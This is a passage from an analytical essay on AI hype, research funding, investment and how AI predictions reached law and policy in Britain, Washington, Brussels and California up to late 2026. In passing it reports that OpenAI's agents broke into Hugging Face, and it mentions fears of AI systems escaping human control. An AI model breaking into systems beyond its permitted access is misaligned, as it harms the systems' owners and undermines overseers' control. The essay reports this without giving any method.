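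Disappointment explains more here than it did in 1973, because customers had tried expert systems and found them inadequate. But many AI companies also sold expensive computers built to run Lisp, the language most AI researchers used, and from about 1987 cheaper general-purpose workstations could do the same work. These companies would have lost their market even if expert systems had met every expectation. Jacob Schwartz also took over DARPA's computing office in 1987 and moved money from AI to other kinds of computing that he thought more promising.

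An AI winter in one country did not always spread to others. According to Hirsch-Kreinsen, the criticism that hurt American and British research around 1970 hardly affected Germany, where AI researchers did not hold their first organised meeting until 1975. After the crisis of the late 1980s, German AI lost much of its commercial support but kept its institutes and some government grants. Exaggerated promises had helped raise the money for the boom, but the AI scientist Jörg Siekmann wrote in 1994 that the boom years had left a research structure unequalled in Europe.

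Galanos thinks the idea of an AI winter is misleading, because AI is a collection of techniques that continued to develop while funding was low. He is right that the metaphor suggests a season that returns regularly. But budgets did fall, and missed promises made them easier to cut. The timing and size of the cuts depended on military policy, rival technologies, university politics and how badly anyone needed the product. No historian has compared enough countries and subfields to say what share of the cuts resulted from disappointed hype.

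### Do promotional words win grants?

Galanos's interviews with British specialists give more direct evidence that promises help raise money. Many admitted that they often had to exaggerate slightly to convince investors and secure funds, even though they thought hype could harm their research. Other researchers have tried to measure the effect by counting words in grant applications. Nearly all of this work concerns medicine, where funders keep large archives.

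Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2022), in *Trends in the Use of Promotional Language (Hype)*, analysed 901,717 abstracts of projects that the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, had supported between 1985 and 2020. They compared how often adjectives appeared in the first and last years, then read examples of the ones whose use had changed. They counted an adjective as promotional if removing it or replacing it with a neutral one would not change the information in the sentence. Of the 139 promotional adjectives, 130 had become more common, including "novel", "critical" and "innovative".

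The average rise for those 130 words was 1,378 per cent, which exaggerates the change because some words started from almost nothing. For example, "sustainable" appeared once in 1985, and its use rose by more than 25,000 per cent. In total, the increases come to 7,690 words per million, or about three more promotional adjectives per average-length abstract. The share of abstracts with at least one such adjective rose from 72 to 97 per cent.

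Millar and colleagues had no rejected applications, so they could not tell whether the words helped anyone win a grant. *Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) covers both funded and rejected proposals. Its data include 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large Danish funder, and 3,210 that staff at an American university sent to the NIH and the National Science Foundation. The researchers calculated the percentage of each proposal's words that were on the list of 139 words, and compared success rates while allowing for factors including the applicant's publications, earlier grants, age and sex.

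In the Danish data, each additional percentage point of promotional words was associated with 46 per cent higher odds of funding. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it does not, so a proposal's chance of funding would rise from 11 per cent to about 15 per cent. Peng and colleagues also report that the probability nearly doubled, from 11 to 21 per cent, but this was for an increase of about two percentage points in promotional words, close to the whole range in the data.

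*Use of Promotional Language in Grant Applications and Grant Success* (Qiu, Peng and colleagues, 2024) reported that promotional language could raise the odds of funding by more than 50 per cent, the figure that journalists and grant advisers are most likely to repeat. The study covered 9,096 applications to a Danish foundation and 2,439 to the NIH. It estimated that a rise of one percentage point in promotional language increased the odds by 47 per cent in the Danish data and 51 per cent in the American data. The American estimate was much less certain, with a plausible range of 10 to 111 per cent.

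Promotional words make up about 1 per cent of a typical proposal, so a rise of one percentage point would mean doubling them. A more typical difference between proposals, 0.4 points, would raise the odds of funding by about 17 per cent and lift an average Danish applicant's chance from 17.4 to nearly 20 per cent. The raw averages differ even less, at 1.02 per cent for funded Danish proposals and 0.98 per cent for rejected ones, or about one word in a proposal of 2,800 words.

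Both teams also recognise that the words themselves may not persuade reviewers. Someone with a new idea has good reason to call it "novel" or "unprecedented", and reviewers may like the idea and ignore the adjective. Peng and colleagues tested whether promotional words accompany new ideas by measuring how unusual each proposal's combination of references was, on the theory that original work combines sources rarely cited together. Proposals with more promotional words scored higher on this measure. One additional percentage point of such words was associated with a rise of 1.4 in a score whose median was 8.

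Novelty could explain the link between a proposal's wording and its funding only if reviewers favoured novel proposals. In the Danish data, the novelty score had no detectable association with funding, so novelty as Peng and colleagues measured it cannot be the whole explanation. The score may miss kinds of originality that reviewers notice, and applicants who write confidently may also plan better experiments or get more help from their universities.

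They also replaced promotional words with neutral synonyms and found that software then rated most proposals as less positive in tone. This is unsurprising because people had chosen the words for being promotional, and the software's ratings can't replace a reviewer's judgment. A convincing experiment would randomly assign reviewers to read the same proposal with or without the promotional words. Qiu and colleagues call for causal research of this kind. Their study does not independently confirm the other one, because the two share four authors and use the same foundation's records from the same years.

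Funders encourage the promotional language that they may also reward. Millar, Batalo and Budgell (2023), in *Promotional Language (Hype) in Abstracts of Publications*, report that 138 of the 139 promotional words also appear in the NIH's own calls for applications, one of which asked for "groundbreaking, paradigm-shifting, or transformative research". They also found that 133 of the words had become more common in 2.4 million journal abstracts from NIH-funded work. When almost every applicant uses these words, they are less useful for telling applications apart, and reviewers may take their absence as a sign of a weak idea.

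Software that drafts grant proposals may change their language again. *The Rise of Large Language Models* (2026) estimates how far American applicants rely on language models. The estimates hardly changed when the researchers removed all 139 promotional words, such as "groundbreaking", from the analysis, so the software's influence on grant writing extends well beyond those words.

The word counts show that strongly worded proposals do slightly better, but not that exaggeration helps, because "novel" is hype as defined earlier only if the evidence does not support it. The effect is also small beside that of an applicant's record, which explains most of the variation in success that Qiu and colleagues could account for.

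### Private investment and the bubble dispute

Companies now invest far more than all these public programmes do. Tom's Hardware reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that the four companies planned to spend 77 per cent more than the $410 billion of the year before. Most of this capital expenditure, or spending on things that last for years, goes on data centres and the chips inside them. In July, Fortune reported that Amazon had raised its plan to about $220 billion.

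Predictions matter to these decisions because current sales are too low to justify the spending. In 2025 Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, said that "misspending a couple of hundred billion dollars" would be very unfortunate, but that being late to superintelligence was the greater risk. By this reasoning, a company could justify the spending even if it thought the prediction was unlikely to come true. For example, a 10 per cent chance of winning $2 trillion would justify spending $200 billion.

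The reasoning is sound for one company but can be wrong for all of them together. If four rivals each estimate a 40 per cent chance of winning the same prize, their estimates add up to 160 per cent, so at least some of them are overconfident. The prize could also be smaller than they think, or competition could force them to pass most of it on to customers.

In *AI's $600B Question* (2024), David Cahn, a partner at the venture capital firm Sequoia, offered a simple way to compare such spending with income. He assumed that companies renting computing power must earn about twice what the data centres cost, because they also need to cover other expenses and make a profit. On that assumption, $725 billion of spending requires $1.45 trillion of revenue over the equipment's lifetime. If the equipment lasts five years, that is $290 billion a year, and next year's spending will require additional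 revenue.

The two leading AI developers together earn less than half of that. Reuters reported in August 2026, citing a source, that Anthropic's annualised revenue had passed $65 billion by the end of July. Annualised revenue is what a company would earn in a year at its current rate of sales. Axios, citing unnamed sources, put OpenAI's figure near $70 billion in *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026), but a report only weeks earlier had put it at a little over $40 billion. Anthropic's $65 billion and the higher OpenAI figure add up to $135 billion.

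The comparison is rough and could err in either direction. Some of the $725 billion pays for warehouses and ordinary cloud computing, and buildings last much longer than chips. The four companies also earn money from AI in other ways, such as by using it to improve their advertising. But OpenAI and Anthropic pass only part of their revenue to the companies whose data centres they use, and they have large costs of their own.

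Investors who think AI is in a bubble, meaning that prices are higher than future earnings will justify, can cite evidence about both customers and suppliers. *The state of AI in 2026*, by the consultancy McKinsey, found that 40 per cent of companies with revenue above $1 billion were expanding their use of AI agents, up from 27 per cent a year earlier. But the share of companies reporting any effect on operating profit stayed at 37 per cent. If buyers do not profit from AI, some will eventually stop paying for it. Suppliers also finance their customers. Nvidia, for example, owns shares in OpenAI, which spends heavily on Nvidia's chips.

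The telecommunications boom of the late 1990s is a close precedent. WorldCom's internet subsidiary, UUNET, claimed that internet traffic was doubling every hundred days, and other companies and the US government repeated the claim. The mathematician Andrew Odlyzko found that traffic was roughly doubling every year. At the claimed rate, it would have grown more than 150-fold in two years, rather than fourfold. Telephone companies laid far more fibre-optic cable than they could use, and WorldCom went bankrupt in 2002. The internet did transform the economy, as its promoters had predicted, but people who had bought the shares still lost money.

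Revenue is a strong argument against the view that AI is a bubble. OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI ended 2025 with combined annualised revenue of $30.4 billion, nearly twice what forecasters had expected. If the reports from this summer are right, two of those companies now earn more than four times that total. These companies have paying customers, whereas WorldCom's traffic was imaginary. The four big spenders also have profitable businesses in advertising, shopping and software, so they could absorb losses that would ruin a start-up.

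McKinsey's 37 per cent is also weaker evidence than it looks, because it is the share of companies with any effect on profit and would not rise if the effect doubled at every one of them. A useful tool may also leave profits unchanged when every competitor buys it, because the benefit goes to customers as lower prices. That would do little to reassure investors, who need some company in the supply chain to make enough money to pay for the data centres.

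The revenue figures show that demand for AI is real, but whether spending $725 billion a year will pay off depends largely on how long the chips remain worth using. If they last three years instead of five, the required revenue in Cahn's calculation rises from $290 billion a year to about $480 billion. Investors are meanwhile paying for further growth. Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported in September that OpenAI was seeking money at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, twenty times the higher estimate of its annualised revenue.

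Disappointing results would now affect AI research funding differently than they did in 1966 or 1973. Back then, officials could end a programme after reading a report, but today most of the money comes from shareholders and lenders, who can all change their minds in the same week.

### Money for research on long-term risk

Warnings about AI also raise money, though far less. In August 2014 Elon Musk recommended Bostrom's *Superintelligence* to his followers and called AI potentially more dangerous than nuclear weapons. Five months later he gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute for research on keeping AI beneficial. In 2021 Vitalik Buterin, who co-founded the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, gave the same institute cryptocurrency then worth about $665 million on paper.

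The largest regular donor to AI safety is Coefficient Giving, a foundation called Open Philanthropy until November 2025. Most of its money comes from Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and his wife, Cari Tuna. Stephen McAleese estimated in *An Overview of the AI Safety Funding Situation* (2023) that the foundation had spent about $336 million on AI safety, roughly an eighth of all its giving. Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, is another major donor, mostly through the Survival and Flourishing Fund.

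Open Philanthropy is an unusually clear case of a prediction leading to spending, because it published the prediction. Holden Karnofsky, who then ran it, wrote in 2016 that there was at least a 10 per cent chance of "transformative AI", with effects comparable to those of the industrial revolution, within twenty years. He did not claim that this was likely, but argued that the stakes were large and that few others were paying for work on its risks, so additional money would go further than in a crowded field. Open Philanthropy also produced Ajeya Cotra's 2020 model of AI timelines, which was meant to help it decide how to spend.

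Critics can question both the 10 per cent estimate and the choice of grants. In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million over three years, largely to gain influence over its approach to safety, and Karnofsky joined the board. OpenAI later became one of the companies whose race for AGI most worries the foundation's allies, so even if the foundation was right about the danger, its grant may have increased it.

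Governments began to spend money on long-term AI risk after the alarm of 2023. In April of that year Britain announced £100 million for a taskforce on the most advanced AI models, which became the AI Safety Institute and later the AI Security Institute. Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency has committed £59 million to a programme to develop mathematical guarantees about how AI systems behave. The US National Science Foundation offered $20 million for research on safe learning systems, of which Open Philanthropy supplied $5 million. Some of this money also covers more immediate dangers such as hacking, so nobody can give an exact total for long-term risk.

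AI companies do their own safety research but rarely publish what it costs. In July 2023 OpenAI predicted that superintelligence could arrive within the decade and promised to use a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far to work on controlling it. It disbanded the team doing this work in May 2024, and Fortune reported that the team had never received the promised share.

The $725 billion that the four companies planned to spend in 2026 comes to about $83 million an hour, so McAleese's estimate of Open Philanthropy's total spending on AI safety by 2023 equals roughly four hours of their spending. Research budgets are a better comparison than data centres, because safety research consists mostly of salaries. Epoch AI estimated that OpenAI alone spent about $5 billion on computing for research and development in 2024, many times what all philanthropists together gave to AI safety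 that year.

How much money safety research needs depends on how likely the danger is and whether more research would reduce it. Such ratios therefore cannot prove that it needs more, though people who warn of catastrophe often cite them as proof. But the figures are evidence that fear of extinction has not become a major source of money for anyone other than a small group of researchers and campaigners. Even if donors and governments together spent $1 billion a year on long-term risk, the four companies would be spending more than 700 times as much to build AI.

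Funding for warnings about AI also depends on a few fortunes. In 2022 the Future Fund, a charity financed by the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, became a large funder of work on long-term risk within months. It collapsed with the exchange that November, leaving some researchers without grants they had counted on. Moskovitz and Tallinn were both early investors in Anthropic, and the charity that controls OpenAI holds about a quarter of the company. If AI shares lost most of their value, much of the money for studying AI's dangers would disappear.

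## How predictions reach law and government

A foundation can act on a prediction as soon as its board agrees, as Open Philanthropy did in 2016. Governments are slower, and predictions usually reach them through other people. Campaigners and scientists publish open letters, and experts testify to committees. Donors fund advisers and fellowships that place people with particular concerns in government offices. Company heads meet ministers at summits, and political leaders repeat the predictions in speeches. Most of these steps leave a record, such as a signature, a transcript or a payroll, but the record seldom shows whether the prediction changed the decision, and writers on AI policy often guess.

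### Britain and the extinction statement

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco research group, published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May 2023. The signatories wanted governments to make "the risk of extinction from AI" a global priority, like pandemics and nuclear war. They included Hinton, Bengio and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, as well as Moskovitz, Tallinn and Buterin, who pay for much of the research on the danger. The statement gives no probability, date or mechanism, which made it easier for people who disagreed about these to sign.

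Eight days later the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, announced that Britain would host the first global summit on AI safety. It met on 1 and 2 November at Bletchley Park. The European Union and 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Several companies agreed to let governments test new models before release, and Bengio took charge of an international report on the science of AI safety.

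The link between the statement and the summit is partly on record. Sunak quoted the statement in full in his 26 October speech announcing the AI Safety Institute. He added that extinction was not a risk "people need to be losing sleep over right now", and asked how anyone could write sensible laws for something they did not yet fully understand. His government therefore set up a body to test models and gave companies no new legal duties. Ministers could agree to this without deciding whether the warning was right, because such a body would be useful either way.

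The dates suggest that the statement did not cause everything that followed. Sunak's government had announced the £100 million taskforce that became the institute in April, five weeks before the statement. On 24 May he met privately in Downing Street with three of the statement's signatories, Altman, Amodei and DeepMind's head, Demis Hassabis, and their joint account of the meeting already mentioned existential threats. Sunak also had a motive unrelated to extinction. In June he told a technology conference in London that he wanted Britain to be the geographical home of AI safety regulation. The statement probably did make it easier to persuade other leaders to come.

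Summits also depend on current politics. France hosted the third in February 2025 and called it the AI Action Summit, without "safety" in the title. The American vice president, JD Vance, told delegates that hand-wringing about safety would not win the AI future. Hinton and Bengio had not withdrawn their warnings in the fifteen months since Bletchley, but the governments taking part had changed.

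### Testimony and advisers in Washington

On 16 May 2023 Sam Altman told a US Senate subcommittee that if AI went wrong it could go "quite wrong", and proposed a federal agency to license the most capable models. In September the subcommittee's two leading members, the Democrat Richard Blumenthal and the Republican Josh Hawley, published an outline for a law that included a licensing body. Congress did not pass such a law. Two years later Altman told another Senate committee that requiring government approval before a model's release would be disastrous.

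The transcript shows that the senators heard the idea of an agency from Altman before they proposed it. They also heard a similar proposal from Gary Marcus, who testified beside him and doubted that current systems were close to AGI. A senator could therefore have supported an agency without believing Altman's predictions.

Some advisers work inside government or help draft its policies. In October 2023 Politico reported that Open Philanthropy was paying for the Horizon Institute for Public Service, which placed fellows working on AI in federal departments and congressional committees. In December it reported, partly from a recording of an internal meeting, that the RAND Corporation, a think tank, had helped draft President Joe Biden's executive order on AI. RAND had received more than $15 million from Open Philanthropy that year. The order required companies to notify the government when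 they trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations (elementary calculations) and to share their safety test results.

The grants are documented, and Politico's recording is good evidence that RAND helped with the drafting. The claim that the foundation's forecasts determined the order's contents is an inference. RAND has advised the American government on weapons since the 1940s and had its own reasons to worry about AI and biological attacks. Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

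Industry also has links to official advisers. Transparency International EU's *TI EU welcomes EU Ombudsman inquiry into Commission AI envoy appointment* lists the posts held by the European Commission's chosen AI envoy. He chairs the supervisory board of Siemens, which has a large stake in the AI market, and sits on the boards of a company that supplies power to data centres and a fund with digital investments. The EU's Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about its institutions, has opened an inquiry into the appointment. His posts give him an interest in optimistic predictions about AI, but they do not show that he has passed any on.

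### California's two bills

The Center for AI Safety published the extinction statement, and its political arm co-sponsored SB 1047, a California bill that state senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. Hinton, Bengio and Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the Stanford computer scientist Fei-Fei Li opposed it. Anthropic asked for amendments and then judged that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its drawbacks.

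The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. He agreed that the state could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, but he would not accept a solution "not informed by an empirical trajectory analysis of AI systems and capabilities". He also objected that the bill covered models based on their training cost, regardless of where they were used, so it would regulate a large model doing harmless work but not a small one making critical decisions.

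Lobbying is the main rival explanation for the veto. Companies with large operations in the state and several Democrats in Congress, including Nancy Pelosi, had campaigned against the bill. Their arguments largely matched the reasons Newsom gave, so his message cannot show whether the evidence or the pressure persuaded him.

Newsom then asked Li and two other experts to lead a group that would advise him on the most capable models. Li had opposed the bill, while one of the others, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment, had signed the extinction statement. In its June 2025 report, the group recommended that companies disclose more about their safety practices and report serious incidents. It accepted simulations and adversarial testing as evidence, as well as harm that had already happened. Wiener drew on the report for a narrower bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed exactly a year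 after the veto.

| | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Who it covers | Developers of models that need more than 10²⁶ operations and $100 million to train | Developers of models that need more than 10²⁶ operations, with the heaviest duties for those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Main duties | Take reasonable care to prevent critical harm, be able to shut a model down, hire outside auditors | Publish a safety framework and follow it, report serious incidents to the state, protect whistleblowers |
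| Harm it is meant to prevent | Mass casualties, or damage of at least $500 million | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or damage above $1 billion |
| Largest penalty | 10 per cent of the cost of the computing power used in training, 30 per cent for a repeat | $1 million for each violation |

SB 53 is process regulation: rules that require reporting, testing or documentation without forbidding anything. It still relies on a prediction, because no AI model had killed fifty people when Newsom signed it. But its duties cost companies little if the prediction is wrong, and the incident reports will give later legislators evidence that Newsom lacked when he vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. Supporters of SB 1047 can answer that reports help little if the first serious incident is a catastrophe.

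### Von der Leyen's "already next year"

On 20 May 2025, Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, the EU's executive, argued for a more flexible long-term budget (*Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*, 2025). Officials had committed 90 per cent of the current one in advance, and her first example of a change they could not have planned for was AI. She said that when governments negotiated that budget, the Commission thought AI would approach human reasoning only around 2050, and "now we expect this to happen already next year". Outsiders have been able to trace this prediction to its sources.

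She had been more careful three months earlier. In the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris, she said that "some expect" models that approach human reasoning within a year. By May, the Commission had adopted that expectation as its own.

Kris Shrishak of the Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for the documents behind the claim and received a reply about three months later. In the open letter that followed, which the blog post *AI a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, the signatories wrote that von der Leyen had relied on statements by Amodei, Huang and Altman, which they called "marketing statements". But L'Indipendente's *La Commissione Europea si allinea ufficialmente alla voce delle Big Tech*, an Italian news article that links to the Commission's reply, also names Bengio. According to the article,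 the Commission also cited its staff's professional knowledge and a review of scientific literature.

If L'Indipendente is right about Bengio, the signatories left out the one named source who does not run a company that profits from AI, and their complaint was somewhat overstated. The Commission's case would still have been weak, because a few prominent people's expectations cannot show what "we" should expect. A broader sample was available in the 2023 survey of AI researchers, whose median forecast gave machines a 50% chance of outdoing people at every task by 2047. That is a much higher bar than approaching human reasoning, but a speechwriter who knew the figure would probably have kept the wording "some expect".

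According to L'Indipendente, the reply contained a link to an address associated with ChatGPT. On 14 November, the council complained to the Ombudsman that the Commission had used a chatbot without disclosing it, possibly against its own guidelines. The link suggests that someone used ChatGPT to find a source, but it does not establish how much of the text a chatbot wrote.

A letter published on 10 November 2025 asked Ursula von der Leyen to retract her comments on superintelligence, check such claims properly in future and make sure that the Commission had independent scientific advice. It had 73 signatories, according to *European Commission asked by 73 scientists to withdraw 'AI hype' statement* (MLex, 2025). *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025) adds that the campaigners feared the Commission would be less able to regulate the companies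 whose claims it repeated. A week later, *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025) reported more than 200 signatories.

The Commission did not retract the statement. RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment* quotes a spokesperson who denied that the Commission was predicting human-level AI in the next year. The spokesperson said the Commission meant that "progress is moving faster than older forecasts suggested", so plans should not depend on forecasts made five or ten years ago. That would have been a sound point to make in May, but von der Leyen instead named a year. Her claim was hype by the working definition, because the Commission had offered no evidence for the date and she used the claim to win support for a budget reform.

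The year she named is almost over, and nobody can say whether she was right, because there is no agreed test for "approach human reasoning". Her defenders can point to GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games, and her critics can reply that games are a small part of reasoning.

The document request produced the Commission's account of where the sentence came from, but did not establish that the sentence changed any spending. Von der Leyen also based her argument for flexibility on floods, the pandemic and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so it did not depend on AI. Shrishak and Birhane describe the costs of policy based on speculation, such as the almost €200 million that the Commission paid Amazon and Microsoft for cloud services between 2020 and 2024, but the speech cannot have caused those payments because they came before it.

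The Commission's AI Continent plan of April 2025 is better evidence for Shrishak and Birhane's argument. The plan sets out official commitments alongside the Commission's prediction that the next generation of models would bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". But when von der Leyen announced in Paris that the EU would add €50 billion to a private pledge of €150 billion for AI, she spoke mostly about competing with the United States and China and getting companies to use the technology.

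Commission President Ursula von der Leyen has also repeated warnings, quoting the extinction statement in her annual address to the European Parliament in September 2023. Altman and Amodei had both signed it, so within two years she repeated an alarming prediction and a hopeful one from the same two men.

### The research commissioner's 40 per cent

On 25 September 2025 Ekaterina Zaharieva, the EU's commissioner for research, claimed in a speech that AI could raise patent filings in materials science by almost 40 per cent. Science|Business, a news service on research policy, concluded that the figure probably came from a paper that its author's university had disowned four months earlier.

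Aidan Toner-Rodgers, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), posted the paper in December 2024. It reported that scientists with an AI tool discovered 44 per cent more materials and that patent filings rose by 39 per cent. In May 2025 MIT announced that it had "no confidence in the provenance, reliability or validity of the data". The preprint has since been withdrawn.

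Zaharieva did not name her source, so the link is an inference, though a well-supported one. Her figure matches the paper's, and none of the materials scientists Science|Business asked knew of another study that measured AI's effect on patents in the field. A Commission spokesperson did not deny the connection but pointed to other studies, including an article in *Nature* that contains nothing about patents.

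Zaharieva's prediction looked like a research result, whereas von der Leyen's was easy to recognise as an opinion. By saying "could", Zaharieva turned one paper's finding into a forecast for a whole field. Her officials could have found the problem by searching for the paper's title, since MIT's statement had been widely reported. The Commission had set aside nearly €100 million for AI in science in 2026 and 2027, but there is no sign that the false 39 per cent figure affected the sum. Johannes Margraf, a chemist at the University of Bayreuth who thinks the paper was the likely source of the figure, says that machine learning has been speeding up materials science for twenty years.

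### The United States in 2026

In June 2026, before the summer's letters and essays, the American government took its most forceful action on AI that year by making Anthropic suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, on national security grounds. Hürriyet Daily News reported that, according to Anthropic and its partners, Mythos could search large amounts of code by itself for unknown security flaws and combine them. At that month's G7 summit in Evian, where Amodei was a guest, von der Leyen said Europe needed safe access to the best models. Her own officials and Europe's banks depend on American software. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that the suspension lasted several weeks and that officials later forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. In both cases officials were reacting to what a model could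 already do and did not need a forecast of AGI.

On 28 July more than 1,200 employees of the leading AI companies published "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories included Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, Jakub Pachocki and Shengjia Zhao. Their main fear was that AI systems would begin to design their own successors faster than people could understand or control them. They wanted Washington to support an international effort to develop the technical and political means of slowing down, because no company could slow down alone without losing ground to its rivals. They did not yet ask anyone to slow down.

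The signatories published their warning about two weeks after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so readers could not easily separate the prediction from the incident. Anthropic had issued a similar warning in June, before the break-in, which suggests that the argument did not depend on it, though the break-in may have affected the number of signatures.

Amodei went further on 12 September in an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies coordinate the pace of progress, and that governments cooperate across borders. Anthropic committed to the first proposal without waiting for others, and Altman, who agreed with the essay, promised to match that commitment. Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic had already put the subject in the news. Hinton has also briefed Congress this year, but briefings, unlike hearings, usually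 have no public transcript, so outsiders can rarely tell what they changed.

Axios reported that President Trump rejected guardrails and thought the only one AI needed was a strong, smart president. But on 29 September he signed an accord with Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI, Anthropic and Musk's SpaceX, which now owns his AI company. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight. Trump called it morally binding, according to iDNES.cz's *Kdo ohlídá umělou inteligenci?*. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that Vance praised the administration's preference for working with AI companies over regulating them at the signing.

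Like Amodei's first proposal, the accord brings in outsiders to check the companies. But each company chooses and pays its own auditor, and the accord contains nothing about the pace of development, which was the subject of both the essay and the letter. The government backed the part of the programme that the companies could have carried out without its support.

In October Trump created a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, with Vance and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, among its members (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). It is to consult consumers, religious organisations and public interest groups as well as AI companies (Fortune, 2026, *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton*). Its tasks include planning for threats that AI makes possible, but Trump described its purpose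 as keeping America ahead. A month later the Justice Department set up its own task force to protect American AI from foreign states, criminal organisations and fraudsters (Engadget, 2026, *DOJ just launched something called the Super Intelligence Task Force*), and neither body has the job of slowing AI down.

Democrats won both houses of Congress in November. In *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, Landes describes two companion bills, from Bernie Sanders in the Senate and Greg Casar in the House. Until the government had a review process, the bills would pause work on systems that need more than 10²⁵ operations to train. They would also create a Department of Artificial Intelligence and permanently ban superintelligence. Violators could face up to 20 years in prison. The training threshold is a tenth of California's, and Epoch AI estimates that GPT-4, released in 2023, exceeded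 it.

Both bills are still in committee and will lapse when the new Congress meets in January, so their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Trump could also veto them. It is unclear whether voters wanted the bills. By Landes's count, voters passed about 33 of roughly 45 local ballot measures restricting data centres, but the campaigns were mostly about electricity bills, noise and strain on local infrastructure.

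Officials met the six companies again on 3 December to set deadlines under the accord. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*, the companies agreed to form an internal safety team and hire an external auditor by 31 December. They also committed to minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027, and will "aim" to have an independent board committee review compliance by the same day. They will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association, according to TNOnline's *EUA*. The controls are to monitor models in "critical areas", which include cybersecurity and biosecurity. 凤凰网's *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面，要求年底前落实AI模型安全监督机制* (2026), citing the American outlet Semafor, reports that nobody has yet fully defined the term, so an auditor hired this month will start work without a full definition of what to audit.

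### What would show that a prediction caused a decision

Political scientists use process tracing to explain single decisions. They list the possible causes and look for evidence that would be likely if one of them had contributed to the decision and unlikely otherwise. For AI policy, the usual candidates are predictions, incidents, rival states and lobbying.

Sunak announced his summit eight days after the extinction statement and two weeks after he met three company heads, so either could have persuaded him. The timing alone can't show whether either did, though dates can rule out a cause, as with the Commission's cloud contracts.

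A leader's own words are weaker evidence of a prediction's influence than they seem, because politicians also quote predictions to defend decisions they have already made. Suppose a researcher starts with a 30 per cent belief that a prediction caused a decision. If a leader moved by the prediction would quote it 90 per cent of the time, and a leader looking for a justification would do so 60 per cent of the time, a quotation raises that belief to only 39 per cent. A private memo from before the decision, showing that officials changed their plan because of the prediction, would be stronger evidence. If such a memo turned up in 40 per cent of the cases where the prediction was the cause and in 4 per cent of the others, it would raise the belief from 30 to 81 per cent. These figures are invented to illustrate why a record from before a decision is better evidence than a speech. The Commission's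 reply to Shrishak's request, which came months after von der Leyen's speech, was weaker evidence than such a memo. It listed the Commission's sources but did not show that officials had changed any plan because of them. Nobody appears to have published such a memo about the EU's budget, Newsom's veto or the White House accord.

The content of a rule is also evidence of what motivated it. SB 53 defines catastrophe by a number of deaths that no model had caused, so past incidents cannot easily explain the definition. The companies' December commitments require controls to ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways". That describes what happened at Hugging Face, so an official could have written those words without believing that superintelligence was near. The Justice Department's task force, with its list of foreign states and criminals, fits the fear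 of rivals better than either.

Between 2023 and 2025, leaders in London, Washington, Brussels and Sacramento heard much the same warnings from much the same people, but their policies differed. Britain set up a testing institute, Biden ordered AI companies to report to the government, and California's governor vetoed one bill and signed another. Such similar warnings cannot explain these differences. They may have put AI on every government's agenda, with local politics and lobbying deciding what each government did.

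Predictions can also affect how officials respond to an incident. If nobody had warned about AI escaping human control, officials might have treated the Hugging Face break-in as an ordinary hacking case and left it to the police. A researcher could test this by comparing their response with the response to human hackers who did similar damage.

From January the Democratic committee chairs will be able to demand records from companies and officials. A draft of the White House accord dated before 12 September would show that Amodei's essay did not start it. A later draft whose writers borrowed his proposal for outside evaluators would be the best evidence yet that a prediction by a company head changed American policy, even if companies had volunteered for the policy.

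## Can a prediction stand in for evidence?

When Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 because it lacked empirical analysis, the bill's supporters could reply that nobody has empirical evidence of a catastrophe before it happens. Their argument is that some of the harms advanced AI might cause would have no precedent, so nobody can measure how often they happen, and that people who wait for the first one may be unable to recover from it. The decision must therefore rest on a reasoned prediction. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) summarises a similar argument by Alex Flint, who wrote in 2021 that highly capable AI is likely this century, that rapid shifts in power have historically brought existential danger, that profit-driven and uncoordinated companies add to the risk, and that prudence demands precaution.

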